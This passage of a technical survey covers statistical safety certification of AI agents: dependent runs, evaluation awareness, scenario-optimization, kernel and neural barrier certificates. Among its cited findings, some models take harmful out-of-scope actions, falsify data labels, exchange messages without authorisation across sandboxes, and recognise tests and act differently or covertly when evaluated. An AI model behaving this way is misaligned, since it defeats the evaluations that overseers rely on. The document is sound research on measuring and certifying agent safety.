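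Agents can be certified despite this sensitivity. If the developer controls the prompt and the tools, the certifier can fix both and limit the certificate to that combination. If users will write their own prompts, the certifier can draw each run's wording at random from those that users are likely to choose, so that wording becomes part of the distribution. The bound then applies to the average risk across wordings, and the risk under a particular wording may be much higher.

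The test tasks also have to be as long as the real ones. Across 23,392 runs, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability falls more than proportionally as tasks become longer and more complex. A certifier who measured the failure rate on ten-step tasks and multiplied it by five could badly underestimate the risk over fifty steps.

Failure rates don't carry over from one model to another either. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra took harmful out-of-scope actions in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found the opposite order in a different task. OpenAI reports that Sol, an earlier model, falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs of that task and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. A certifier therefore can't reuse one model's bound for a newer model or assume that the newer model is safer.

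### Dependence between runs

Runs can depend on each other because they share something, such as a task, a test server or a stored memory, or because the agents influence each other directly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents had exchanged messages without authorisation, even though about 1,200 of them were in separate sandboxes (Greenblatt's summary, 2026). If agents coordinate so completely that either all of them cause harm or none does, 1,200 runs give no more information about the rate of harm than one.

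For milder dependence, statisticians group the runs into clusters, such as all runs of the same task. The correlation r within clusters measures how much more alike two outcomes from the same cluster are than two from different clusters. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if all runs in a cluster always end the same way. With N runs in clusters of n,

effective number of runs = N/(1 + (n − 1)r).

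For 1,000 runs in clusters of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the runs count as about 345 independent ones. If the agent causes harm in 1.5% of its runs, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.65 percentage points instead of 0.38.

This formula follows from the variance that Milletarì and Kundu derive for M tasks with n runs each. Let v be the variance of the true success probability between tasks, and q the average variance of a single outcome within a task. The variance of the overall success rate is then

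q/(nM) + v/M.

The correlation between two runs of the same task is r = v/(q + v). Substituting this gives (q + v)/(nM) × (1 + (n − 1)r), which is the variance for nM independent runs multiplied by the denominator above.

Repeating the same tasks reduces only the term with q. If the 1,000 runs in the example cover 50 tasks, raising the number of repeats from 20 to 200 per task gives 10,000 runs, but the effective number of runs rises only from 345 to 478 and cannot exceed 500 however many repeats are added. A single run on each of 1,000 independently chosen tasks would give an effective number of 1,000. A certifier who wants the average rate of harm should therefore choose new tasks when they cost no more than repeats.

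Milletarì and Kundu show that ignoring the clusters can greatly understate the standard error. They simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, while the correct calculation gave 0.073. The 400 attempts provided about as much information as 47 independent ones.

The effective number describes the typical size of the error. Using it in a theorem about independent runs is not generally valid, because the runs are still not independent. If the clusters are independent, the certifier can keep one randomly chosen run from each, or treat each cluster's average as a single observation. In the example this leaves only 50 observations, but many standard theorems then apply.

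The steps of a single rollout can form a cluster too. If the Markov assumption holds, the agent's moves on separate visits to the same abstract state are independent draws. If it fails, those moves may all depend on something the abstract state omits, such as a planted instruction the agent read at the start. A report that mentions 50,000 observed transitions should also give the number of rollouts they came from.

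### When the model can recognise a test

Test runs can be independent and come from one fixed distribution, yet still not represent the agent's behaviour in use. The hardest case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a run is a test. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more test runs only give a more precise estimate of the rate under test, not the rate in use.

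Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they also found that adding or removing reasoning about the test changed how often the model acted covertly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, cite a larger rise in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where expressed awareness went from 20% to 80% over training.

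Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which kind each was. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on the models' awareness of being tested, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

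A model may distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it, so its written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it does so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of the six models studied.

Even the lower limit is high for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found expressed awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one setting of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Partly because of this, and partly because it had only three days to test, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

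Suppose a model never does harm in runs it recognises as tests, and otherwise does harm as often as it would in use. If it recognises half of the tests, the rate of harm in use is twice the measured rate. If it recognises 95% of them but mentions this in only half of the tests, the rate in use is twenty times the measured rate, but someone relying on the transcripts would estimate a factor of only two.

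Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that behaviour hardly changes when reasoning models say they are in a test. Other work cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* found effects that differ between models in both size and direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model may even behave worse in a test because it assumes its actions have no real consequences. A certifier therefore can't correct the measured rate by a standard factor. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

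The most promising remedy is to build the tests from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn, while another language model simulated the tool responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Where neither model had shown signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

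These simulated runs did not fully match real ones. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI says the results are more useful as a signal about internal deployment than as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

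The method is attractive for barrier certificates because it resembles restart access, in that the tester restores a realistic situation and samples what happens next. But a language model simulates the tool responses, so transition probabilities estimated this way would partly reflect the simulator's behaviour. Replaying one turn also doesn't show what the agent would do over a full horizon.

### Checks to run first

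A certifier can look for these problems in a pilot study before collecting the full sample. The certifier should record the exact model version, prompt, tools, temperature and reasoning effort for every run. For models behind an endpoint, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a cheap test that needs only the model's output. The test looks for prompts on which the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability, because even a tiny change to the model can strongly affect how often each one appears. The certifier can send these prompts before, during and after data collection and compare the answers.

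The pilot should also repeat one set of tasks on several dates and compare the failure rates, which could reveal changes outside the model too. This is difficult when harms are rare. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 2,300 independent runs on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, but only about 200 to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. It therefore makes sense to also compare more frequent events that come before harm, such as the agent obtaining production credentials. If the rates clearly differ between dates or versions, the certifier shouldn't pool the runs, because the pooled rate may not be accurate for any of them.

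The same comparison works for prompt wordings and tool descriptions. The certifier can run the same tasks with several wordings of a prompt that a user would consider equivalent. Where real logs exist, the certifier can also compare how often the agent reaches particular intermediate states in tests and in use. A large difference between tests and use suggests that the test tasks are unrepresentative or that the model recognises them as tests, but a small difference doesn't rule out different behaviour in the rare dangerous states.

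The certifier can estimate the correlation by comparing how much failure rates vary between clusters with how much they would vary by chance. Suppose the agent fails in 10% of its runs and each cluster has 20 runs. If the runs were independent, the clusters' failure rates would have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/20), or 6.7 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 11.4 points, the variance is 2.9 times as large as expected, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. The certifier should repeat this with the runs grouped by task, by date and by server, because grouping by task alone would not show whether all the failures happened on one afternoon.

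This estimate is also unreliable when harm is rare. At a 1% rate of harm, 1,000 runs give only about ten harmful runs to compare. If they come from ten different tasks, the correlation may be small, but if all ten come from the same task, the certifier has in effect found one problem ten times. When there are too few failures to tell how strong the dependence is, it is safer to count clusters instead of runs.

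## Computing a barrier from samples by scenario optimization

Even if behaviour is stable and the samples are independent, a certifier has to turn the data into a function B that meets the four barrier conditions. Salamati and colleagues do this with a scenario program, an optimization problem that imposes a condition only at sampled states, although it has to hold at every state. They developed the method for physical systems, and their examples are room temperatures and a car.

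### From the barrier conditions to a convex program

The certifier first chooses the form of the barrier, usually a polynomial in the state variables with unknown coefficients. The program then searches for the coefficients, the level λ, the drift allowance c and one further number, K. This K is the most by which any condition may fail, and the program makes it as small as possible. For a desired risk bound ρ and a horizon T, the conditions are

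- B(x) ≥ −K for every state x
- B(x) ≤ 1 + K for every starting state x
- B(x) ≥ λ − K for every state x in the unsafe set
- E[B(Xₜ₊₁) | Xₜ = x] ≤ B(x) + c + K for every state x
- (1 + cT)/ρ ≤ λ + K.

With K = 0, the last condition rearranges to the risk bound (1 + cT)/λ ≤ ρ. If the smallest possible K is zero or negative, the resulting function is a barrier certificate. A negative K means that every condition holds with a margin.

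At any given state, B and its expected value one step later are both linear in B's coefficients, even if B is nonlinear in the state. The program is therefore convex, so any local optimum is also global, and a standard solver can handle millions of conditions.

The solver can't handle infinitely many states or an unknown expectation, so Salamati and colleagues draw N states independently from a distribution of their choice and impose the conditions only at those states. They start the system N̂ times from each sampled state and replace the expectation with the average of B over the N̂ next states, plus a small number δ to allow for error in the average.

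### The acceptance test

Let K* be the smallest K for the sampled program. The true K may be higher, because the conditions could fail at states that nobody sampled. The method accepts the barrier only if

K* + L · G⁻¹(ε) ≤ 0.

With confidence 1 − β, the probability that a new state drawn from the same distribution violates the conditions with slack K* is at most ε. The bound ε depends on β, N and the number of unknowns in the program, and for large N it shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

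The function G turns this probability into a distance. G(r) is a lower bound on the probability that a sampled state lands within distance r of any given state. For uniform sampling from a box, the probability is lowest at a corner, where only part of the surrounding ball lies inside the box. The violating states have total probability at most ε, so they cannot fill a ball of radius greater than G⁻¹(ε). Every violating state is therefore within about that distance of a state that meets the conditions.

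L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change as its input changes. Here the function is the amount by which a condition fails. Moving from a state that meets the conditions to a nearby state can increase that amount by at most L times the distance between them. The sum in the test is therefore the largest possible failure at any state. If it is zero or negative, the conditions hold everywhere.

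### Three rooms

Salamati and colleagues applied the method to a simulation of three adjoining rooms, treating its equations as unknown. The rooms start between 17 and 18 °C, and harm occurs if a room reaches 29 °C. The horizon is three five-minute steps. They wanted a risk bound of 20% with 99% confidence.

They drew 6 million states uniformly from a box in which each temperature ranges from 17 to 30 °C. With 400 next states for each, this makes 2.4 billion transitions. The solver returned K* = −0.46 for a quadratic barrier with ten coefficients. For this sample size ε is 4.36 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a distance of 0.263 °C. With L = 1.5, the test gives

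−0.46 + 1.5 × 0.263 = −0.066.

The sum is negative, so the method certifies that the rooms stay safe for three steps with probability at least 80%. The barrier gives this guarantee for every permitted start, whereas about 21 harmless rollouts would support the same bound only for a randomly drawn start.

The barrier has c = 0.627 and λ = 14.872, so its exact bound over 3 steps is (1 + 3 × 0.627)/14.872, or 19.4%. The bound reaches 99.5% at 22 steps. From 23 steps on, a little under two hours, it exceeds 100% and the barrier gives no guarantee. Solving a new program with a longer horizon might give a better barrier.

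Most of the drift allowance is a safety margin. At the sampled states, the average of B rises by at most c + K* − δ = 0.627 − 0.46 − 0.05 = 0.117 per step. The remaining 0.51 covers unsampled states and errors in the averages, and the bound includes it at every step.

The true risk in this example is practically zero. The simulated rooms have no heater and the surroundings are at 10 °C, so rooms at 18 °C cool to about 17.6 °C in one step, with random disturbances of about 0.01 °C. When Salamati and colleagues computed a barrier from the known equations, the risk bound was still 12.5%. Sampling therefore accounts for only part of the gap between the bound and the true risk, and the rest comes from the barrier method itself.

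By the same equations, all three rooms are below 17 °C after the third step, outside the box of sampled states. The theorem requires the system to stay inside this box. Leaving it is harmless for rooms that only get colder, but another system could leave the box and re-enter it in the unsafe set.

### Growth with the dimension of the state

The number of sampled states needed grows very quickly with the number of state variables, because the samples can't leave a large gap in any direction. Suppose we add more rooms but keep the 13 °C edges, L = 1.5, K* = −0.46 and the same confidence. The test allows a distance of 0.46/1.5, or 0.307 °C, however many rooms there are. The table gives the approximate number of sampled states needed for a quadratic barrier.

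| State variables | Coefficients of the barrier | Sampled states needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 700 |
| 2 | 6 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.8 million |
| 5 | 21 | 34 billion |
| 10 | 66 | 7 × 10²⁰ |

In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.307 centered at a corner of the box covers only about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the box's volume, so ε can be no larger than that. The program has 69 unknowns (66 coefficients, λ, c and K), and at this confidence it needs about 96/ε sampled states, or 7 × 10²⁰. With 400 next states for each, a simulator producing a billion transitions per second would take about nine million years.

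### A gap in the proof

Salamati and colleagues separately bound the error in the averages over next states, using Chebyshev's inequality. The average of N̂ independent draws is off by more than δ with probability at most M̂/(N̂δ²), where M̂ is an upper limit on the variance of one draw. In the three-room example this bound is 0.005/(400 × 0.05²), or 0.5%, which they subtract once from the confidence of the whole certificate.

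Chebyshev's inequality doesn't justify this step. It bounds the error at a single state, and the program uses 6 million. If each state has up to a 0.5% chance of an error larger than δ, as many as 30,000 states could have such errors on average. The inequality also applies only to a function chosen before anyone sees the data, but the solver chooses the barrier afterwards and favours coefficients for which the sampled averages happen to be low. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) make this second objection in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* and conclude that the step needs more justification.

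In the three-room example, the gap is probably harmless. Where the barrier is steepest, the standard deviation of an average over 400 draws is about 0.002, and δ is more than 20 times as large. If the noise is normally distributed, an error as large as δ is extremely unlikely at any of the 6 million states. But this argument requires knowing the noise distribution, and the method is supposed to work without that knowledge.

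Agents can produce noise that is much harder to estimate from samples. The made-up agent with production credentials has a 0.5% chance per step of deleting data, which takes B from 2 to 100. About 13% of samples of 400 moves would contain no deletion. In those samples, the average of B would be about 0.5 too low, which is ten times the δ in the room example.

A certifier can close the gap by fitting the barrier on one data set and checking it, unchanged, on fresh next states. The permitted error probability then has to be divided among all sampled states. Capping the barrier at λ makes it possible to use Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper limit for bounded quantities, and the number of next states per sampled state becomes

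N̂ ≥ (λ²/2δ²) · ln(N/βₛ),

where βₛ is the error probability for all the averages together. For the three rooms this gives about 925,000 next states per sampled state instead of 400.

Wu and colleagues' bound holds even for a barrier fitted to the same data. For barriers based on an expectation, however, it generally holds for only one state and one step at a time. The bound also requires known equations of motion, as does the infinite-time guarantee in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026).

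### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The acceptance test is only as reliable as L, and an upper limit on L is hard to find for a system with unknown equations. An earlier conference paper, *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021), calculated L = 2,160 for the temperature of a single room. The formula for L requires limits on the next temperature and on how strongly it depends on the current one, so the certifier must already know something about the equations. The certificate took 1,018,779 sampled states, with 4,445 next states for each.

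For the three rooms, Salamati and colleagues estimated L from data instead. They measured the slope between many pairs of sampled states and extrapolated to the largest slope that could occur. This estimate may be too low, and the stated 99% confidence doesn't account for that.

Differentiating the published barrier polynomial to check the estimate gives a slope of about 4.7 where all three rooms are at 30 °C. The theorem requires L to bound the slopes of both B and the drift condition, and with L = 4.7 the test would give +0.77 and fail. The example can still be made to work, because the conditions other than drift hold when checked directly on the polynomial. Only the drift condition then needs L, and under the simulation's equations its slope never exceeds about 0.7.

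The same paper's result for a heating controller is harder to defend, because the estimate of L is 12 but the barrier's slope must exceed 1,200 somewhere between 23 °C and 27 °C. The barrier rises from at most 1 to at least 4,817 over that range. A certifier who estimates L should at least compare the estimate with the slope of the finished barrier.

### Two variants that aim to use fewer samples

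The basic method computes ε from the number of unknowns in the program. *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati and Zamani, 2022) proposes a "wait-and-judge" approach that solves the program first and then counts the support constraints, the sampled conditions whose removal would change the solution. If there are few, ε is smaller and the same data support a stronger conclusion. In an example with two water tanks, Salamati and Zamani report that 70,000 sampled states are enough for a guarantee that requires 1,337,297 with the earlier method.

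The example doesn't establish this saving. For the run with 70,000 states, Salamati and Zamani used the largest possible number of support constraints instead of the actual count. Their acceptance test also leaves out the size of the box, which the longer paper includes through the function G. Including it changes the result from −0.0165 to about +0.81, so the barrier fails the test.

*Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, by Salamati and Zamani, presents a repetitive approach. The certifier solves a smaller program and checks the solution on fresh states. If too many of them violate the conditions, the certifier draws a new sample and tries again. Smaller samples mean more rounds, but the rounds can run in parallel. Salamati and Zamani report that the approach reduces computation by roughly two orders of magnitude.

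Using fresh states does not fix the gap in the proof, because the method reuses the same noise draws at every state and in every round. This reuse also requires control over the system's randomness. A tester might fix a language model's random seed, but not a colleague's reply to an email.

Both variants still need L, and the number of sampled states they require still grows with dimension. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave 7 × 10¹⁸ sampled states in the ten-dimensional case.

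### The requirements applied to an agent

The method requires restarting the system from every sampled state. Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, notes that scenario methods may need millions of independent trajectories and therefore suit simulators. Suppose one step of an agent in a sandbox takes a second and costs one cent. Collecting the 2.4 billion transitions of the three-room example would then take about a month with a thousand sandboxes running in parallel, and would cost $24 million. A large developer could afford this, but the example has only three state variables.

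The tester also needs a sampling distribution that reaches every region of the state space. This distribution doesn't have to match how often the agent meets each state in use, because the drift condition must hold at every state. If some region has zero probability, G(r) is zero for small r, and the test may fail however many samples the tester draws. Ordinary rollouts give many regions zero probability. Sampling uniformly from a space of text embeddings doesn't work either, because most points don't correspond to a transcript the tester could restore.

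A usable Lipschitz constant is even less likely. A change of 0.01 °C in a room hardly affects what happens next, but changing "staging" to "production" in an agent's pending command can decide whether the next step is harmless. If two such states are 0.01 apart in embedding space and the expected value of B after the next step is 2 in one case and 100 in the other, that expectation alone has a slope of 9,800. With three state variables and the same K*, replacing L = 1.5 with 9,800 would multiply the number of sampled states by nearly 300 billion. An estimate of L from sampled pairs would probably miss such a steep slope, because few pairs would straddle the boundary between the two cases.

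Embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, far more than in the last row of the table. The method is more plausible for an agent whose risk depends on two or three quantities that the tester could set directly in a sandbox, such as money spent and the number of open orders. The certifier would still have to show that the rest of the transcript doesn't matter and that the agent's behaviour changes gradually with these quantities. Spending limits are a likely exception, since an agent may act quite differently just below a limit than just above it.

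When an abstract state is made of true-or-false facts, there are only finitely many states, and a certifier with restart access can visit all of them. It then doesn't need L, G or ε and only has to estimate the averages. A scenario program is unsuitable here because any two states differ in at least one whole fact, so a sampled state gives little information about its neighbours.

Estimating those averages can still take many restarts. For the made-up agent with credentials, the variance of B after one step is about 48. With Chebyshev's inequality, guaranteeing an estimate within 0.05 of the expected value with 99.5% confidence takes about 3.9 million restarts from that one state. Adding this 0.05 to the drift allowance would raise the bound over 50 steps from 1.5% to 4%.

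## Learning a barrier from transition data with kernels and neural networks

Scenario optimization estimates the barrier's expected next value separately at every sampled state, so the three-room example needed 400 next states for each of its 6 million states. Kernel methods need far fewer transitions, because the estimate at one state also uses transitions from similar states. With a neural network, the barrier no longer needs a fixed polynomial form, but someone then has to check the trained network.

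### Estimating the expected value with a kernel

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two states are. Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, mostly use the squared exponential kernel, which for a single state variable is

k(x, x′) = σ² · exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

The kernel equals σ² for two identical states and falls towards zero as the states move apart, quickly if the lengthscale ℓ is small. It also defines a class of functions, built from weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different states, and a norm that measures how complex each function is.

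The data are N transitions, each consisting of a state xᵢ and the state xᵢ⁺ that followed it. For any barrier B in the class, the estimate is

E[B(Xₜ₊₁) | Xₜ = x] ≈ w₁(x)·B(x₁⁺) + … + w_N(x)·B(x_N⁺).

The weights are w(x) = (K + N·a·I)⁻¹ k(x), where K is the table of similarities between the N sampled states, k(x) lists their similarities to x, I is the identity matrix, and a is a small constant that limits overfitting to noise. The weights don't depend on B. Combined with just one observed next state per sampled state, they estimate the conditional mean embedding, which represents the distribution of the next state and gives the expected value of every function in the class.

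Every weight approaches zero far from all sampled states, and so does the estimate. Zero is the lowest value a barrier can take, so regions with no data look safe without a correction.

### The allowance for sampling error

The correction is an uncertainty set, which contains every embedding within some radius R of the estimate. Schön and colleagues require the drift condition to hold for all of them, which they ensure by requiring

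estimated expected value + R·b·σ ≤ B(x) + c,

where b is an upper limit on the barrier's norm. If the set contains the true embedding with probability 1 − β, the drift condition holds with that confidence for every barrier that passes this test. The solver may therefore pick the barrier after seeing the data, which Salamati and colleagues' use of Chebyshev's inequality did not allow.

The margin R·b·σ weakens the guarantee over a long horizon. At the state where B is lowest, the expected value of B can't fall as long as the system stays in its state space, so if the estimate there is accurate, c must be at least as large as the margin. With a level of 1 on the unsafe set, the guarantee is useful only if cT is below 1, which for 50 tool calls requires a margin below 0.02.

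The proof assumes that the true embedding belongs to a class of functions that the kernel defines and that the certifier knows a valid radius R. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical formulas for R are usually far too conservative and that people often choose it by hand. Choosing R by hand leaves its confidence level unknown.

The method computes the barrier as a finite sum of sine and cosine waves. Such a sum can change only by a limited amount between the points of a fine lattice, so a linear program can enforce the conditions everywhere by checking only the lattice points, without a Lipschitz constant. The method also approximates the estimated expected value with the same waves, but measuring the resulting error is left to future work.

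### Results for systems with one to three state variables

*LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2026) turned the method into a software tool. The tool takes the starting set, the unsafe set and a list of independent transitions from uniformly drawn states, with every state variable visible. In the simplest example, a single number halves at each step and receives normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. It starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and is unsafe at 0.9 or above and at −0.9 or below. LUCID certified safety over 15 steps with probability 93.07%, although the equation implies a risk of less than one in a billion. A solver confirmed the barrier, which was possible only because the equation was known.

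The table shows harder benchmarks, each with 1,000 transitions and a horizon of five steps. Barr2 and Barr3 are standard nonlinear test systems with added noise. In the car benchmark, a neural network controls the car as it overtakes another vehicle. The two results for Barr2 and Barr3 with R = 0 come from Casablanca and colleagues, and the others come from Schön and colleagues.

| System | State variables | Radius R | Certified probability of safety |
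|---|---|---|---|
| Barr2 | 2 | 0 | 63.17% |
| Barr3 | 2 | 0 | 51.63% |
| Barr3, 71 coefficients | 2 | 0.001 | 36.3% |
| Barr3, 199 coefficients | 2 | 0.001 | 50.0% |
| Car | 3 | 0 | 53.7% |
| Car | 3 | 0.021 | 5.07% |

Schön and colleagues simulated Barr3 10,000 times from one starting point and estimated an 85–88% probability of safety. The certified figures cover every permitted starting point, including less favourable ones, so conservative bounds do not explain the whole gap between them and the simulated estimate.

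Setting R = 0 makes no allowance for sampling error. Both papers say that such results certify safety only for the distribution estimated from the data, not for the real system. The radius of 0.001 for Barr3 also seems too small. A rough calculation from the reported noise and kernel gives a typical sampling error of at least 0.003, even if all 1,000 transitions contributed equally to the estimate.

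For the car, R = 0.021 gives a margin of 0.897 at every step. If the estimate were accurate and the car stayed inside its state space, that margin would rule out any guarantee over five steps. So the 5.07% can arise only if the estimate is too low somewhere or the car leaves that space.

LUCID took one second on the one-dimensional example, three to five minutes on Barr2 and Barr3, and 94 minutes on the car. The car's lattice has 70 points per dimension, or 343,000 in total. A system with ten state variables would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ points at the same density.

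### Checking the kernel assumption for an agent

Instead of requiring known dynamics, the kernel method assumes that similar states lead to similar distributions of next states, with similarity defined by the kernel. Schön and colleagues argue that this smoothness assumption can be much more flexible than a Lipschitz constant. But a kernel with a long lengthscale will average the outcomes of two commands that are identical except that one contains "staging" and the other "production".

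Data can't confirm the assumption that the true function lies in the kernel's function class. With the squared exponential kernel, a finite data set can't refute it either, because some function in the class passes through any finite set of values. A certifier can test the estimate's predictions on new transitions and find where they are poor, but only in regions with data.

If the abstract state is a set of true-or-false facts, the certifier can use a kernel that equals 1 for identical states and 0 for different ones. The kernel's function class then contains every function of the state, so the first assumption holds. But the estimate for each state becomes little more than the average over observed transitions from that state, so the kernel no longer reduces the amount of data needed.

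The method also needs restart access, because the certifier must observe a step from each of many uniformly drawn states. Schön and colleagues suggest that dependent data could be handled with an effective sample size, but don't prove a bound for that case.

### Why a low training loss proves nothing

In the neural route, the barrier is a network, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss that penalises violations of the barrier conditions. For the drift condition, the penalty at a sampled state x is

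max(0, average of B over the observed next states − B(x) − c).

The other conditions have similar penalties. A loss of zero means the network meets all the conditions on the training data. It does not show whether the conditions hold at states between the samples, where a flexible network can take almost any value, or for outcomes missing from the sample.

The made-up agent illustrates the second problem. If the training sample contains no deletions, a network could assign 1 to both working states and 100 to the deleted state, and reach zero loss with c = 0. The apparent risk bound would be 1% for a run of any length, but the expected value of B actually rises by about 0.5 per step when the agent holds credentials.

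*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states that learned certificates "carry no guarantee due to neural approximation errors" until someone verifies them. One check is to evaluate the certificate on a dense grid. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses 50 points per dimension to validate a network trained on a simple one-dimensional system. Such a check can expose errors, but it isn't a proof without a Lipschitz constant.

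### Checking the network with a formal verifier

A verifier can search the whole state space for a violation. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alternate between training and verification in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*. If the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, they add that state to the training data and train again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists or when someone stops the process.

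The verifier needs the system's equations, which Wooding and colleagues reconstruct from a single trajectory. They start with a dictionary, a list of mathematical terms such as x, x² and sin x, and assume that it includes every term in the true dynamics. A sufficiently varied trajectory then determines the unknown coefficients exactly if the system is deterministic and the measurements are noise-free. If the dictionary lacks a needed term, the verifier may prove that the wrong system is safe.

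Nobody could write such a dictionary for a language-model agent or check that it was complete. The method also assumes a deterministic system, and an agent is not deterministic. Verification can be slow even for small mathematical problems. Schön and colleagues tried a solver of this kind and several global optimizers on a minimal version of their kernel problem, and none finished in a reasonable time.

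### Checking the network on new data

A held-out check tests the barrier on data not used in training. Suppose the certifier fixes the barrier, draws 1,000 new states independently and finds that all satisfy the conditions. Then, with 99% confidence, at most 0.46% of states drawn in the same way violate them. If the barrier fails and the certifier retrains it, the next check needs new data.

The drift condition must hold at every state, so this result alone doesn't make the network a barrier certificate. The certifier can get further by checking whole rollouts. Suppose the barrier meets the other three conditions, and at most a fraction v of rollouts visit a state where the drift condition fails. Then

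P(harm within T steps) ≤ (1 + cT)/λ + v.

The first term covers runs that reach harm without visiting such a state, because the supermartingale argument still applies to them. The second covers all runs that do visit one. If 1,000 new rollouts contain no violation, v is at most 0.46% with 99% confidence. But checking the drift condition would take many restarts from every state the rollouts visited.

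In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) avoid these restarts by limiting the barrier's actual rise at each step instead of its expected rise. Over T steps, each rise must be smaller than 1/T of the gap between the barrier's highest starting value and its lowest unsafe value. A run that meets this condition at every step can't reach an unsafe state within those T steps. They mainly study a deterministic system with a random starting state, but they say the method also applies to random dynamics.

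A guarantee is also possible without holding out data. The bound on the probability of failure on a new run depends on compression, which means finding a small subset of the training runs that would produce the same network. If the network also satisfies the conditions on the remaining runs, those runs act much like a test set. The bound therefore doesn't grow directly with the number of state variables or network weights. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) gives an algorithm that builds this subset during training from the samples with the largest loss.

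This approach replaces knowledge of the dynamics with the assumption that the runs are independent and come from the distribution the agent will meet in use. A pilot study can partly check this assumption for a language-model agent, but it may not reveal that the model behaves differently in tests than in use. It is also hard to limit how much the barrier's value rises at every step when an agent can go from harmless work to a deletion in one tool call.

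### Barriers over a learned encoding

A certifier can let a network compress each observation into a short list of numbers instead of choosing state variables by hand. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) did this for agents trained by reward in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and controlling a four-legged robot (Ant). They encoded the pixels the agent saw with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. They then fitted two linear barriers to the encoded states, one around a strict safe region and one around a looser one.

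The reported lower and upper bounds on the probability of violating the safety constraints use 1,000 trajectories and have a stated confidence of 99.9%. After the agent trained further on situations between the two barriers, the bounds narrowed from 11–41% to 9–18% for Ant and from 21–48% to 10–15% for CartPole.

These percentages apply to runs of the original agent, not to the encoding. The algorithm counts violating trajectories before it fits the barriers, and the formula for the bounds uses only this count, the number of trajectories, the number of barrier parameters and the confidence level, so the encoding affects the bounds only through the number of parameters. But the safe regions are defined on encoded states, and the percentages don't guarantee that every original state encoded inside a region is safe. For example, a single image of the cart doesn't show which way the pole is moving,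 so a safe state and an unsafe one could look the same.

Another problem is that the formula gives a bound of zero for a barrier with one parameter and no observed violations, regardless of the number of trajectories. The theorem from which Prashant and Easwaran derive the formula gives about 0.7% for 1,000 trajectories in the same case, so the reported bounds may be too optimistic.

A barrier over an encoding can still certify the original system. If e(s) is the encoding of an original state s, then B(e(s)) is simply a function of s. It is a valid certificate if all four barrier conditions hold for every original state, including

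E[B(e(Sₜ₊₁)) | Sₜ = s] ≤ B(e(s)) + c.

Checking only the average over states with the same encoding gives a weaker result, which requires assuming that the encoded states are Markov. The encoder must also give unsafe states different encodings from starting states, because the barrier has to be low at starting states and high at unsafe ones.

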